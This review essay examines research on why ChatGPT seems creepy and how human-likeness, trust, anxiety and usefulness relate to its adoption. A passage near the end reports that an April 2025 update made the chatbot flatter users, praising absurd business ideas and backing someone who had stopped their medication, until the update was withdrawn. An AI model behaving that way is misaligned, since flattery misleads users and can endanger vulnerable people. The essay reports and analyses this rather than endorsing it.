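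Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, argue that human-like robots are unnerving because their looks lead people to see a mind in them. They distinguish two parts of a mind: experience, the ability to feel things such as pain or fear, and agency, the ability to plan and act. They predicted that machines with experience would disturb people but machines with agency would not.

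In three experiments near Boston, participants rated how "uneasy", "unnerved" and "creeped out" they felt, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). Most were in their twenties or younger.

| What participants saw or read about | Version | Average unease |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Video of a robot (120 people) | Filmed from behind, showing its wiring | 1.32 |
| | Human-like face visible | 1.77 |
| Description of a supercomputer (45 people) | Like a normal computer, but more powerful | 1.22 |
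| | Able to plan and control itself | 1.36 |
| | Able to feel hunger, fear and other emotions | 3.27 |
| Description of a man (44 people) | Normal | 1.88 |
| | Unable to plan | 1.98 |
| | Unable to feel | 2.88 |

The supercomputer is the most relevant to ChatGPT because it had no human-like appearance. People found it much more unnerving when they believed it could feel, but hardly more when they believed it could plan. In the robot experiment, participants who thought the robot could feel were more uneasy (β = 0.42), while believing it could plan made no significant difference. Gray and Wegner's explanation is that people expect humans to have feelings and machines to have none, and are disturbed when either expectation is violated. They suggest that a sophisticated chatbot that conveys emotions could be unnerving too.

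That goes well beyond their evidence. Only about 15 people read each description of the computer, and the text stated as fact that it could feel. Hunger and fear are also alarming feelings for a supercomputer to have, and people might have been less bothered by one that felt joy. A ChatGPT user only sees phrases such as "I'm sorry to hear that", which many people probably take as politeness.

In Stein and Ohler's *Venturing into the uncanny valley of mind* (2017), 92 people wore virtual-reality headsets and watched two digital characters have an emotional, sympathetic conversation. ZME Science's *The uncanny valley of the mind* describes the characters as a man and a woman in a virtual plaza. Everyone saw the same recording. The researchers varied only what they told people about whether humans or computers controlled the characters, and whether the characters followed a script or acted on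 their own.

Stein and Ohler found that participants thought the scene was eerier when they believed the characters were AIs acting on their own. Their ratings of how human and how attractive the characters looked didn't differ significantly, so looks can't account for the result, which Stein and Ohler call the "uncanny valley of mind". Human-controlled characters also seemed eerier when their sympathy was scripted. Sympathy that seems false may therefore be unsettling too, and some ChatGPT users may see its kind remarks as false.

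Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues (2020) used written descriptions of robots in four online experiments. Robots that could feel seemed eerier than robots that could plan, and both seemed eerier than robots that were mere tools. The ability to plan may therefore also cause some unease, although it hardly did so in the supercomputer experiment.

Other results don't fit as well. Alipour and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which Stein and other researchers showed 134 people either a text interface or a human-like figure, run by either a simple algorithm or a complex AI. People found the human-like figure especially eerie when it ran on the simple algorithm. De Freitas and colleagues found that people felt more comfortable with perfectly human-like robots when told the robots were capable of consciousness, though worries about what makes humans distinct remained. One way to reconcile the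 findings is that people expect feelings from something with a human body but not from a computer, and dislike a mismatch. In that case, claiming to have feelings would make ChatGPT creepier, because it has no body.

### Not knowing what the chatbot wants

*On the nature of creepiness* (McAndrew and Koehnke, 2016) describes the feeling as a response to a threat that may or may not exist. A mugger with a gun is terrifying, but few people would call him creepy, because the danger is obvious. When a stranger merely behaves oddly, running away seems rude and staying seems risky, so people remain on guard. McAndrew and Koehnke propose that this reaction evolved because missing a real danger can do far more harm than a false alarm.

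McAndrew and Koehnke tested the idea in an online survey of 1,341 people, more than three-quarters of them women. Respondents agreed strongly that they feel uncomfortable around creepy people because they can't predict their behaviour (4.33 out of 5). They were neutral about whether they usually understand a creepy person's intentions (2.96). McAndrew and Koehnke count both answers as support, but a neutral average is weak support for the idea that unclear intentions are essential. The survey also asked about people, not chatbots, and it shows what respondents associate with the word "creepy", which may not be what causes the feeling.

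*What Is Creepiness, and What Makes ChatGPT Creepy?* (2024), an essay in the journal Leviathan, applies a similar idea to chatbots, drawing on a theory that people feel creeped out when they have trouble understanding another mind and find this threatening. ChatGPT can make users feel they are dealing with a thinking, feeling being that may be malicious. In many of the essay's cases, users had to prompt the chatbot creatively and persistently before it revealed what it supposedly "really" thought. Three days after ChatGPT's release, for example, one user said on Twitter that he had got it to tell him "what it really thinks about us humans".

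Such revelations are poor evidence of hidden intentions. A language model continues the text it receives, so someone who keeps asking for a secret dark side is likely to get one. But a user who doesn't know this may struggle to tell whether the answer is a joke, a fault or a threat. The essay relies on striking cases, so it can't show how often ordinary users feel this way in everyday use.

Researchers could test whether signs of feeling or unclear intentions disturb people by using a chatbot that ends every answer with "I'm so happy I could help!" The phrase should bother people if the cause is signs of feeling, but very little if the cause is unclear intentions, because it is harmless and completely predictable.

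### Being known too well

A technology can also be creepy without seeming human. *Exploring Creepy Futures* (Ramirez Gomez and Stawarz, 2025) names both data collection and human-like features as sources of creepiness when they clash with social norms and expectations. McAndrew and Koehnke's highest published average rating for a creepy person's behaviour was for watching someone before approaching them (4.55 out of 5).

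Langer and König (2018), in *Introducing and Testing the Creepiness of Situation Scale (CRoSS)*, give the example of a family that suddenly gets advertisements for baby products because an algorithm has inferred that someone in it is pregnant. The family doesn't know what the company has learned about them, or how. Langer and König expect such advertisements to be less creepy if the company explains where it got the information.

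This kind of creepiness differs from a reasoned worry about data. *Creepy Technology* (Woźniak, Karolus and colleagues, 2021) describes research in which people found phone apps creepy without expecting any particular harm. A lawyer may calmly decide not to paste a client's contract into ChatGPT, while someone else may just feel watched. Both could have told Pew that concern about their personal information was a major reason they didn't use chatbots.

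ChatGPT's memory feature could make it seem creepy. Suppose a woman mentions her divorce while drafting a letter in March, then asks for holiday ideas in June and gets suggestions for single parents. She might find this thoughtful, or unsettling if she had forgotten mentioning the divorce. In April 2025, TechCrunch reported that ChatGPT had started calling some users by name without being asked, which some found creepy. Using a name reveals nothing the user doesn't already know, so the surprise may have been the problem.

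A machine that can read people's thoughts may be especially unsettling. *Mind Reading Machines* (Grundke, Stein and Appel, 2024) reports two experiments, with 335 and 536 people, in which robots that detect thoughts seemed eerier than robots that detect emotions. In the earlier experiments, by contrast, robots that had emotions seemed eerier than robots that could plan. The abilities that unsettle people in a machine's own mind may therefore differ from those that unsettle them when a machine reads theirs.

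A chatbot with a voice might also be listening all the time. *Creepy Assistant* (Phinnemore, Reza and colleagues, 2023) points out that voice assistants such as Alexa are always on, and that their tone, gender and personality lead people to see them as human. Users have also found it creepy when assistants whisper or correct themselves mid-conversation. The worry about constant listening applies less to ChatGPT's voice mode, which users start themselves.

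### How researchers measure creepiness

Langer and König developed their scale in four studies with 882 Americans and Germans. In three of them, participants watched a video of someone whose computer freezes. Before this person can send a text message asking a friend for help, a stranger phones, describes the problem exactly and offers to fix it. Participants then rated statements from 1 to 7. The final scale has ten statements in two groups:

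- Emotional creepiness: for example, "I had a queasy feeling" and "I had an indefinable fear during this situation"
- Creepy ambiguity: for example, "I did not know how to judge this situation"

Americans rated the video 4.51 on average for emotional creepiness and 4.38 for ambiguity, and the German averages were similar. People who gave a high rating for one tended to give a high rating for the other, but the correlation was only about 0.5, so someone can be confused without being frightened.

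People with higher creepiness scores also tended to be more concerned about privacy, more anxious about computers, and less likely to feel that the situation was transparent and under control. Because creepiness overlaps with computer anxiety, an acceptance model that includes both may underestimate the effect of each, just as ease of use may have masked the effect of anxiety in the UTAUT study.

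Woźniak and colleagues wanted to measure how creepy a device seems at first sight. They held ten focus groups, wrote a long list of statements and reduced it to eight:

| Part of the scale | Number of statements | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Implied malice | 2 | "I think that the designer of this system had immoral intentions." |
| Undesirability | 3 | "I would feel uneasy wearing this system in public." |
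| Unpredictability | 3 | "I don't know what the purpose of the system is." |

Each answer is scored from 1 to 7. The malice score is multiplied by 1.5 so that its two statements count as much as the three in each of the other parts. The total ranges from 9 to 63. In a test with 100 people, logging in to a computer with brain waves scored 35 on average, compared with 22 for typing a password.

The scale fits wearable devices better than chatbots. Someone who is certain that ChatGPT's designers are immoral and its design unethical might give both statements a 7, which makes 21 points ((7 + 7) × 1.5). If they know what ChatGPT is for and aren't embarrassed to use it, the other two parts could add as little as 3 points each. The total of 27 would be much closer to the score for the password than to the score for the brain waves, even though this person completely distrusts ChatGPT's makers.

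*Applying the perceived creepiness of technology scale to social robots* reports that a robot that doesn't seem creepy at first may still have problems that the scale misses. ChatGPT users might become uneasy about its memory only after weeks of use.

Phinnemore and colleagues developed a separate seven-item scale for voice assistants because neither older scale had been tested with voice technology. It covers control, privacy, behaviour and value. The two older scales have no questions about whether a machine seems to have feelings either, so researchers who want to test this explanation for creepiness have to add their own.

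### Does eeriness reduce trust?

Alipour and colleagues reviewed 53 studies of eeriness and trust, using a broad definition of trust that included competence and willingness to interact. Forty-one tested whether the two were linked. Seventeen found that eeriness affected trust directly, 24 found an effect that was indirect or depended on something else, and 10 found none, with some studies counted twice. They conclude that eeriness often reduces trust, but that the effect depends largely on the user, the task and how competent the machine seems.

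In one study, people entrusted less money to robots whose faces fell into the uncanny valley. In another, with 441 people, an eerie-looking virtual doctor was no less persuasive than other virtual doctors, and a good bedside manner mattered more. A third found the usual dip in trust for almost-human robots among younger and middle-aged adults, but people aged 60 and over trusted robots more the more human they looked. If this also holds for chatbots, a nearly human manner probably isn't what keeps older people away.

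The evidence has serious weaknesses. In about four in five studies, participants looked at pictures, videos or transcripts instead of interacting with the machine. Forty-six of the 53 studies relied entirely on self-reports, and the same number gave no statistical justification for their sample size. Fourteen had fewer than 50 participants. None measured trust through people's behaviour in a live interaction, for example by checking whether they followed a machine's advice. Counting studies also gives a small experiment as much weight as a large one.

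The biggest limitation in applying these findings to ChatGPT is the type of machine studied. Twenty-five of the studies used robots and 21 used virtual characters, while only two used chatbots and two used voices without a body. Most of the findings are therefore about faces and bodies, which ChatGPT's text doesn't have.

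## Does human-likeness put people off ChatGPT or draw them in?

In surveys, students who see more human qualities in ChatGPT tend to like it slightly better and be slightly more willing to use it. But people who find it creepy tend to enjoy it less and be less inclined to keep using it. The findings are compatible because people react differently and the surveys measure different things. Almost all the respondents already used ChatGPT, so the surveys leave out people who were put off at the start.

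### When a chatbot seems creepy

In *Creepiness*, published before ChatGPT existed, Rajaobelina, Prom Tep and colleagues (2021) asked 430 consumers to get a car-insurance quote in a simulated chat with a chatbot and then fill in a questionnaire. People who found the chatbot creepier were less loyal customers, partly because they trusted it less and felt more negative emotions. The chatbot seemed less creepy to people who found it easy to use, and creepier to those who worried about privacy, were anxious about technology or preferred dealing with a person.

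Unease may have less effect on people's use of ChatGPT than on their use of an insurer's chatbot. A customer who dislikes the insurer's chatbot can try another insurer, but someone who feels uneasy about ChatGPT may still want its help with essays, recipes and letters.

Baek and Kim (2023), in *Is ChatGPT scary good?*, surveyed 421 people online about their motives for using ChatGPT, how creepy they found it and how much they trusted it. The creepier people found it, the less they intended to keep using it. Those who used it for social interaction found it creepier, while those who valued personalised answers found it less creepy. The second result is a little surprising, since a chatbot has to know something about people to personalise its answers. Perhaps people who want such answers have already decided they don't mind it knowing about them.

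People who used ChatGPT to get things done faster found it creepier but also trusted it more. People who found it creepier tended to be less inclined to keep using it, while those who trusted it more tended to be more inclined to.

*Modeling Student Loyalty in the Age of Generative AI* (2025) examines how finding ChatGPT creepy relates to students' loyalty to it. To measure creepiness, the study asked 242 South Korean university students who had used ChatGPT in the previous three months to rate three statements from 1 to 7: that using it gave them a queasy feeling, made them uneasy and somehow made them feel threatened. Loyalty combined preferring ChatGPT to other chatbots, planning to continue using it and being willing to recommend it.

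The model is based on the assumption that creepiness affects loyalty only through enjoyment and trust. Trust here means confidence that personal data are safe.

| Link in the model | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Creepiness to enjoyment | Negative |
| Creepiness to trust | Negative |
| Enjoyment to loyalty | Positive |
| Trust to satisfaction | Positive |
| Trust to loyalty | Not significant |
| Satisfaction to loyalty | Not significant |

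Enjoyment is therefore the only route from creepiness to loyalty with a significant link at every step. Students who found ChatGPT creepy were also less confident that their data were safe, but this lower confidence wasn't associated with lower loyalty. This fits the American surveys, in which many people use chatbots despite worrying about privacy.

The model accounted for 61.5 percent of the variation in loyalty, but it also included usefulness, novelty and perceived intelligence, so we can learn little about the effect of creepiness from that figure. The researcher couldn't form a comparison group of non-users because nearly every Korean student used ChatGPT.

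The researcher suggests that developers could make ChatGPT less creepy by giving it a more human-like appearance or a customisable avatar. The survey didn't test this, and research on almost-human faces is a reason to doubt it.

### When human-likeness makes ChatGPT more appealing

Polyportis and Pachos-Fokialis surveyed 355 students in the Netherlands who had all used ChatGPT for their studies. The students rated five statements about how human-like ChatGPT is from 1 to 7, such as "ChatGPT is more humanlike" and "ChatGPT is conscious of its actions". The average rating was 3.34, below the midpoint of 4, and the statement about consciousness had the lowest rating (2.66). Students who saw ChatGPT as more human-like had a more positive attitude to it, and students with a more positive attitude intended to use it more and did use it more.

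The published coefficients are in scale points. Multiplying each by the standard deviation of its predictor and dividing by the standard deviation of attitude gives a rough standardized coefficient (β). For anthropomorphism, this is 0.203 × 1.31 ÷ 1.62 ≈ 0.16.

Packeer Mohamed, Baharom and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Intelligence and Perceived Anthropomorphism as Additional Predictors of ChatGPT Usage Behaviour*, added those two predictors to UTAUT. They surveyed 384 students at a university in northern Malaysia, all of whom had used ChatGPT.

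| Predictor | Dutch study: β for attitude (approximate) | Malaysian study: β for intention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usefulness (performance expectancy) | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Anthropomorphism | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Social influence | – | 0.21 |
| Ease of use (effort expectancy) | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Resources and support | – | 0.15 |
| Perceived intelligence | – | 0.14 |
| Novelty | 0.12 | – |
| Trust | 0.10 | – |

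(A dash means that the model didn't link the predictor to that outcome.)

In both studies, anthropomorphism mattered less than usefulness but at least as much as ease of use. Anthropomorphism was more weakly linked to actual use. In the Malaysian study, the β was 0.182 from anthropomorphism to intention and 0.406 from intention to actual use, so a student one standard deviation higher on anthropomorphism would use ChatGPT only about 0.07 standard deviations more (0.182 × 0.406). The measure of use was also odd. One of its three statements was "I use the free version of ChatGPT", so a student who paid for a subscription would score lower.

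Some of the survey statements about anthropomorphism are close to praise. Students who like ChatGPT are more likely to agree that it "feels natural and not artificial" or is "elegant in engaging", whether or not it reminds them of a person. Part of the link may therefore come from liking ChatGPT in general.

A study of 192 students at a private university in Seoul came closer to measuring first impressions. A third of the students had never used ChatGPT when the study took place in April 2023. Each student chose a topic (careers, relationships or academic pressure) and had two ten-minute conversations with ChatGPT about it, one to get information and one to get advice about a personal difficulty. They then rated two kinds of human-likeness from 1 to 5. The cognitive kind concerned thinking, with statements such as "ChatGPT seems to speak with consciousness", and the affective kind concerned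 feeling, with statements such as "ChatGPT seems to understand my emotions".

Neither kind of human-likeness had a significant direct link to the intention to continue using ChatGPT. But students who rated ChatGPT as more human-like found it more useful, and those who found it more useful were more willing to continue using it. The indirect effect through usefulness was 0.14 for cognitive human-likeness and 0.19 for affective human-likeness. The indirect effect through emotional comfort, such as a sense of stability from talking to ChatGPT, was 0.06 for cognitive human-likeness and not significant for affective human-likeness.

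The researchers also tested whether human-likeness put students off by making them worry about privacy or about AI dominating humans. These indirect effects were all close to zero. But the researchers didn't ask about creepiness, so they could have missed students who felt uneasy without having either worry.

The link between affective human-likeness and usefulness was weaker among students who knew more about AI, by about 0.2 points for each standard deviation of extra knowledge. People who know that a language model produces text by predicting likely words may be less impressed when it seems to understand their emotions.

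Choi and colleagues found a similar indirect pattern in Korean online communities devoted to AI. Perceived intelligence and anthropomorphism influenced the beliefs that predicted the intention to adopt ChatGPT.

### How both findings can be true

An average can hide opposite reactions, as with fear of losing one's job. If a one-standard-deviation increase in human-likeness raised the intention to use ChatGPT by 0.3 standard deviations for 80 percent of people and lowered it by 0.3 for the other 20 percent, the average effect would be 0.18 (0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.3), the same as in the Malaysian study. The coefficient would also be 0.18 if everyone reacted equally. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to ask about human-likeness and creepiness in the same survey, which neither the Dutch nor the Malaysian study did.

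The kind of human-likeness also matters. In the experiments on machines that seem to feel, a supercomputer with emotions disturbed people much more than one that could plan. Most anthropomorphism statements in the Dutch and Malaysian surveys are about sounding natural, and none is about having emotions. A student could agree with nearly all of them because ChatGPT writes fluent, relevant answers, but still feel uneasy if it wrote that it was lonely.

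The Seoul study complicates this, because it linked affective human-likeness to greater usefulness. But the statements it used to measure affective human-likeness included whether ChatGPT seems to understand the user's emotions, which is different from having its own. A student stressed about exams may get better advice from a chatbot that recognises the stress, even if the chatbot has no emotions itself.

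Reactions also depend on what people want from a chatbot. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) uses a survey of 202 people and 30 interviews to study heavy users of ChatGPT and of Replika, a chatbot designed as a companion. Human-like qualities attracted these users, but people who use a chatbot every day are probably more likely than others to like its manner. In the insurance study, people who preferred dealing with a human tended to find the chatbot creepier.

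The effect of human-likeness may also differ by country. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Factors Affecting the Continuous Intention to Use ChatGPT*, compared ChatGPT users in South Korea and the United States. One difference they list is that the Koreans regarded human-likeness as a reason to trust ChatGPT. In both countries, people who trusted ChatGPT more were more willing to keep using it. The 2025 creepiness study and the Seoul study surveyed only Koreans, so their results may not apply to Americans.

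Latulippe and Ladhari (2026), in *Chatbot Adoption*, reviewed 202 papers published from 2015 to 2025, mostly on customer service chatbots. They concluded that human-like traits are among the main reasons people adopt chatbots, but that too much human-likeness can make a chatbot seem creepy. This suggests that adoption rises with human-likeness up to a point and then falls, whereas the Dutch and Malaysian models fit a straight line. If ChatGPT were too human-like for a few users, a straight line would still show a positive effect overall.

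### What an experiment would need

Only an experiment can show whether ChatGPT's manner itself makes people use it more or less. Researchers could randomly give people one of three versions of the same chatbot:

- a plain version that answers without greetings, opinions or "I"
- a conversational version that sounds like a knowledgeable person but never mentions feelings
- a warm version that also expresses feelings, such as being happy to help

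The versions of the chatbot would have to give answers with the same facts, accuracy and length. Otherwise people might prefer the warm version because it explained more, or dislike it because it took longer to read. The participants should include people who have never used ChatGPT and people who gave it up. The researchers would measure creepiness, trust and enjoyment, then let participants choose whether to use the chatbot and count how many were still using it some months later.

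Such an experiment would need to be large. Suppose 10 percent of people stop using the plain version and 13 percent stop using the warm one. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, the researchers would need about 1,800 people in each group. Most of the studies of creepiness and trust described so far had fewer than 600 people in total.

In three experiments on travel advice, Kim and Kim (2024), in *ChatGPT personalized and humorous recommendations*, found that people were more satisfied with personalised recommendations than with humorous ones, and more willing to visit the places suggested. In another experiment, the difference in satisfaction was no longer significant when people believed the adviser was human, so people may judge jokes differently when they come from a machine. But both kinds of reply were human-like, and the personalised ones may also have been more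 useful. The experiments don't show how either would have compared with a plain answer.

In a larger four-week trial, published in 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day and randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice. At first, people who used a voice seemed less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than those who used text, but this advantage shrank among heavy users, especially those with the neutral voice. The researchers studied loneliness, dependence and contact with other people, not creepiness. Participants had also agreed to use ChatGPT daily, so the trial couldn't show whether the chatbot's manner would have made them stop using it.

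### How users reacted when ChatGPT's manner changed

OpenAI has changed ChatGPT's manner several times, and users have complained about both too much warmth and too little.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made the chatbot flatter people. Users posted screenshots of it praising absurd business ideas and supporting someone who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and wrote that such conversations "can be uncomfortable, unsettling, and cause distress". The small number of users who tried the new version before its release had seemed to like it, though some expert testers thought something was slightly off. OpenAI concluded that it had relied too much on short-term feedback. An experiment on ChatGPT's manner that lasted only a few days could have the same flaw.

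The opposite complaint came in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Many users found the new model cold and curt, and some wrote that they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI gave paying users access to GPT-4o again, and about a week after the release it made GPT-5 warmer. Users were also angry because OpenAI had removed the older models without warning, and because a fault in the system that chose which model answered had made GPT-5 seem less capable on its first day.

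OpenAI gave GPT-5.1 a warmer default manner in November 2025 and added more preset personalities. In February 2026 it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good, and some users protested again. OpenAI said only 0.1 percent of users were still choosing the model each day, but with about 800 million weekly users, that could be several hundred thousand people. The share was higher among paying users, the only ones who could select GPT-4o.

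These episodes show that some users care a great deal about how ChatGPT writes to them and that no single style suits everyone, but they don't show how many people left because of it. ChatGPT grew from about 500 million weekly users in spring 2025 to about 800 million that October, so new users far outnumbered any who quit. Complaints are also a poor guide to how many people were put off, because someone who dislikes a chatbot's style can close it, while someone who misses the old version has a reason to campaign for its return.

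The complaints are even weaker evidence about non-users, because the people who missed GPT-4o had grown attached to it over months of use. Non-users may know of the episodes only from news stories about a chatbot that flattered people or about users who mourned it. Such stories could make ChatGPT seem creepy to them, a reason for not using it that Pew didn't list.

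## Which barriers best predict use, and do they weaken with experience?

Of the four barriers, distrust of ChatGPT's answers is most strongly linked to people's intention to use it, and students who lose trust in it also tend to use it less. Creepiness and anxiety have much weaker links. People seem to become less uneasy and less worried about wrong answers as they gain experience, but they don't necessarily use the tools more.

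### The same students, eight months apart

Most surveys of ChatGPT users question people only once. Polyportis (2024), in *A longitudinal study on artificial intelligence adoption*, questioned the same 222 students in the Netherlands twice, eight months apart. The first survey reached 420 students through an online recruitment platform, and 355 of them had used ChatGPT for their studies. Of those 355, 244 answered again, and 222 of them were still students. The 355 are almost certainly the same students as in the study of anthropomorphism by Polyportis and Pachos-Fokialis, so the two papers aren't independent evidence.

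The students rated statements from 1 to 7 about their use of ChatGPT, their trust in it, how creepy they found it and their perceived behavioural control (the belief that they are able and free to use it). Polyportis then calculated standardised coefficients for how well each factor predicted use in the first survey, and for how well a change in each factor predicted a change in use.

| | First survey | Eight months later | β for use, first survey | β for change in use |
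| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use | 3.67 | 3.05 | – | – |
| Perceived behavioural control | 4.93 | 3.50 | 0.436 | 0.118 |
| Trust | 3.84 | 3.08 | 0.193 | 0.386 |
| Creepiness | 2.81 | 2.34 | −0.127 | −0.139 |

All the changes and coefficients are statistically significant. The three factors, together with age and gender, accounted for about 38 percent of the variation in use at the start and 25 percent of the variation in how use changed.

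Perceived control best predicted who used ChatGPT most at the start, but trust best predicted whose use rose or fell. One possible reason is that new university rules made students feel less free to use ChatGPT but didn't stop many of them. Polyportis suggests that such rules lowered perceived control, but the surveys didn't include questions about the rules.

### Why use fell although creepiness fell

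Students who found ChatGPT less creepy over time tended to use it more, but the average student also lost trust and control, which went with using it less. Polyportis gives a range for each coefficient in scale points. The middle of each range shows how much use changed, on average, when a factor changed by one point and the others stayed the same. Multiplying this by the average change gives a rough idea of what each factor contributed:

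| Factor | Average change | Change in use per point | Expected change in use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust | −0.76 | 0.465 | −0.35 |
| Perceived behavioural control | −1.43 | 0.17 | −0.24 |
| Creepiness | −0.47 | −0.25 | +0.12 |

If the links are causal, the drops in trust and control would have lowered use by about 0.6 points, while the drop in creepiness would have raised it by a fifth as much. The net effect would account for about three-quarters of the actual 0.62-point fall in use.

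The timing of the second survey may also have played a part. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022 and Polyportis submitted the paper in October 2023, so the second survey must have taken place between the end of July and mid-October 2023. The statements about use concerned learning activities and assignments, and many students have few of those in late summer.

### Weaknesses of the Dutch study

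Everyone in the study had already used ChatGPT, and average creepiness ratings were well below the scale's midpoint of 4. The coefficients therefore mostly describe mild unease that hadn't stopped people from using ChatGPT, and don't show the effect of strong unease on people who haven't tried it.

The study also can't show what caused what. Students may have used ChatGPT less because they trusted it less, or they may have stopped needing it and then become more critical of it. News about cheating could have lowered trust, control and use at the same time.

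The strangest result is the correlation of −0.25 between the same students' use in the two surveys. People who use a tool more than others usually still do so some months later, which gives a positive correlation. Here, students who used ChatGPT more than average at first tended to use it less than average later. The test statistic Polyportis reports for the fall in use fits only a negative correlation, so the minus sign isn't a misprint. The other test statistics imply correlations of about −0.13 for trust, and more ordinary values of about 0.33 for control and 0.37 for creepiness.

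The keenest early users may really have lost interest after experimenting, while cautious students caught up. A data error could have the same effect, for example if one survey's answers were scored in the wrong direction. Nothing in the paper indicates such an error, but if it had affected the second set of answers about use, the true average would be 4.95 (8 − 3.05), not the reported 3.05, and use would have risen. The coefficients for change would then be wrong too, so they need confirmation from another study.

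### Averages over many studies

*Unveiling the Drivers of ChatGPT Adoption* (Santini, Bui and colleagues, 2026) is a meta-analysis, which averages the results of many studies. It covers 30 studies with 14,037 respondents in 16 countries. The table shows how strongly each belief correlated with the intention to use ChatGPT, with the 95 percent confidence interval for each average.

| Belief | Results combined | Average correlation | Confidence interval |
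| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credibility | 12 | 0.60 | 0.47 to 0.70 |
| Positive attitude | 10 | 0.58 | 0.50 to 0.65 |
| Usefulness | 29 | 0.56 | 0.50 to 0.62 |
| Enjoyment | 13 | 0.52 | 0.46 to 0.59 |
| Social influence | 9 | 0.50 | 0.40 to 0.59 |
| Ease of use | 23 | 0.49 | 0.41 to 0.56 |

Credibility, the belief that ChatGPT's output is trustworthy and accurate, is roughly the opposite of distrusting its answers. It had the highest average, but the intervals overlap so much that it isn't clearly ahead of usefulness.

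The confidence intervals apply to the averages, and results from individual studies varied far more widely. For every belief, chance explained less than 10 percent of the variation between results. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that a new study could easily find a correlation anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.8 for usefulness and from about 0 to 0.9 for credibility.

Whether credibility or usefulness better predicts intention to use ChatGPT also depends on how researchers think the two are related. Santini and colleagues' model assumes that credibility affects intention only by making ChatGPT seem more useful and easier to use. Under that assumption, the total effect on intention is about 0.20 for credibility and 0.50 for usefulness. But if we use their average correlations in a simpler model, where both beliefs predict intention directly, the coefficient is about 0.41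 for credibility and 0.34 for usefulness.

In *The Role of Trust and Attitudes In the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence*, a meta-analysis of 40 studies, Samaniego Cho, Hainselin and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite order, with usefulness influencing intention to use AI through trust and attitudes. Both orders are plausible. Someone who catches ChatGPT making up references will find it less useful for essays, while someone who gets a lot of good help from it may come to trust it.

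A much larger group of recent studies gives lower figures for usefulness. *Generative AI Acceptance in Higher Education* (2026) found 119 eligible studies from 2026 alone and combined 11 to 20 of them for each of six links. The average β was 0.33 from usefulness to intention and 0.21 from ease of use to intention. These are lower than Santini and colleagues' correlations partly because a β leaves out what a predictor shares with the others. But *A Meta-analysis of College Students' Intention to Use Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Diao, Li and colleagues, 2024) found an average correlation of only 0.389 for usefulness in 27 studies, so the choice of studies also affects the figures.

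For four of the six links in the 2026 analysis, the range where a new study's result would probably fall included zero. Location explains some of the differences between studies. Ease of use had a β of 0.09 in Chinese samples and 0.29 elsewhere, while social influence had a β of 0.25 in Chinese samples and 0.17 elsewhere. A barrier that matters in one country may therefore have little effect in another.

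### How the barriers compare with usefulness

Santini and colleagues couldn't calculate an average for AI anxiety or for how human ChatGPT seems because too few studies had measured them. The closest available pooled result for a worry concerns privacy. In *The influence of privacy concern on AI adoption*, Thompson and Mullins (2025) found a correlation of −0.32 between privacy concern and AI adoption, and the studies they combined had similar results. But the total sample was only 644, and a simple correlation can't show how much of the link would remain after accounting for usefulness.

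For the other barriers, the fairest comparison is between coefficients from the same model. Three of the studies described earlier allow this:

| Study | Outcome | Factor | β of the factor | β of usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bolívar-Cruz and Verano-Tacoronte | Intention | Fear of using ChatGPT | −0.065 | 0.739 |
| Lee and colleagues | Intention | Worry, concern and anxiety | −0.07 | 0.23 |
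| Polyportis and Pachos-Fokialis | Attitude | Trust | 0.10 | 0.47 |

Usefulness had between three and eleven times the effect of the other factor. The Dutch study of change over time didn't measure usefulness, so we can't make the same comparison for creepiness. The study's coefficient for creepiness, −0.127, might have been closer to zero if it had accounted for usefulness, since students who find ChatGPT creepy may also find it less useful.

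Trust has a small coefficient in the third study's Dutch model, although credibility had the highest average correlation in the meta-analysis. The Dutch model also included usefulness and several other beliefs that overlap with trust, and it predicted attitude rather than intention. Distrust may well matter a great deal to people who consider an unreliable tool useless, but in a model like this much of its effect would be attributed to low usefulness.

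Barriers can also affect different people in opposite ways. *Acceptance of AI-assisted English language learning tools in higher education* found that more anxious students were more favourable to AI tools on all four measures of acceptance. It suggests that students who care most about their English may be both more anxious and more interested in help. As with fear of losing one's job, such opposite effects could cancel out in an average.

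Anxiety may also limit how much other factors, such as knowledge of AI, increase trust. *Psychological predictors of continued ChatGPT use among university students* found that students who knew more about AI tended to trust ChatGPT more, but that this link was weaker among students with more AI anxiety. An anxious student might learn how language models work without trusting them more. A statistical model that includes anxiety only as a separate predictor would miss this interaction. The study surveyed only current users, and only once.

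All of these effects shrink further between intention and use. The 2026 analysis found an average β of 0.52 from intention to use, so an effect of −0.07 on intention would become about −0.04 on use (−0.07 × 0.52). *Penerimaan Konsumen terhadap Penggunaan ChatGPT dalam Pemasaran Digital* (Susanti, Waskito and Kussudyarsana, 2026), an Indonesian review of 115 articles on consumers and generative AI, found that only about one in six followed intentions through to actual use.

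### What changes with experience

A barrier can weaken in two ways. People may feel it less, as when a chatbot that once seemed creepy becomes familiar, or they may feel it just as much but no longer let it affect what they do. Studies that follow people over time mostly measure the first. In the Dutch study, creepiness fell, but Polyportis doesn't give coefficients for use at the second survey, so we can't tell whether the link between creepiness and use weakened too.

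Two newer studies followed people who used other AI tools:

| | Dutch students, ChatGPT | American employees, Copilot | Chinese students, AI language models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Period | 8 months, to 2023 | 8 weeks, 2025 | 18 months, 2024–2025 |
| People | 222 | 124 | 524 |
| Scale | 1 to 7 | 1 to 5 | 1 to 7 |
| Usefulness | – | 3.85 → 3.62 | 5.24 → 4.12 → 4.14 → 4.65 |
| Trust | 3.84 → 3.08 | 3.20 → 3.24 | 4.38 → 3.96 → 3.92 → 4.49 |
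| Worry about accuracy and privacy | – | Less common | 6.08 → 5.46 → 4.71 → 4.02 |
| Creepiness | 2.81 → 2.34 | – | – |

(A dash means that the study didn't measure it.)

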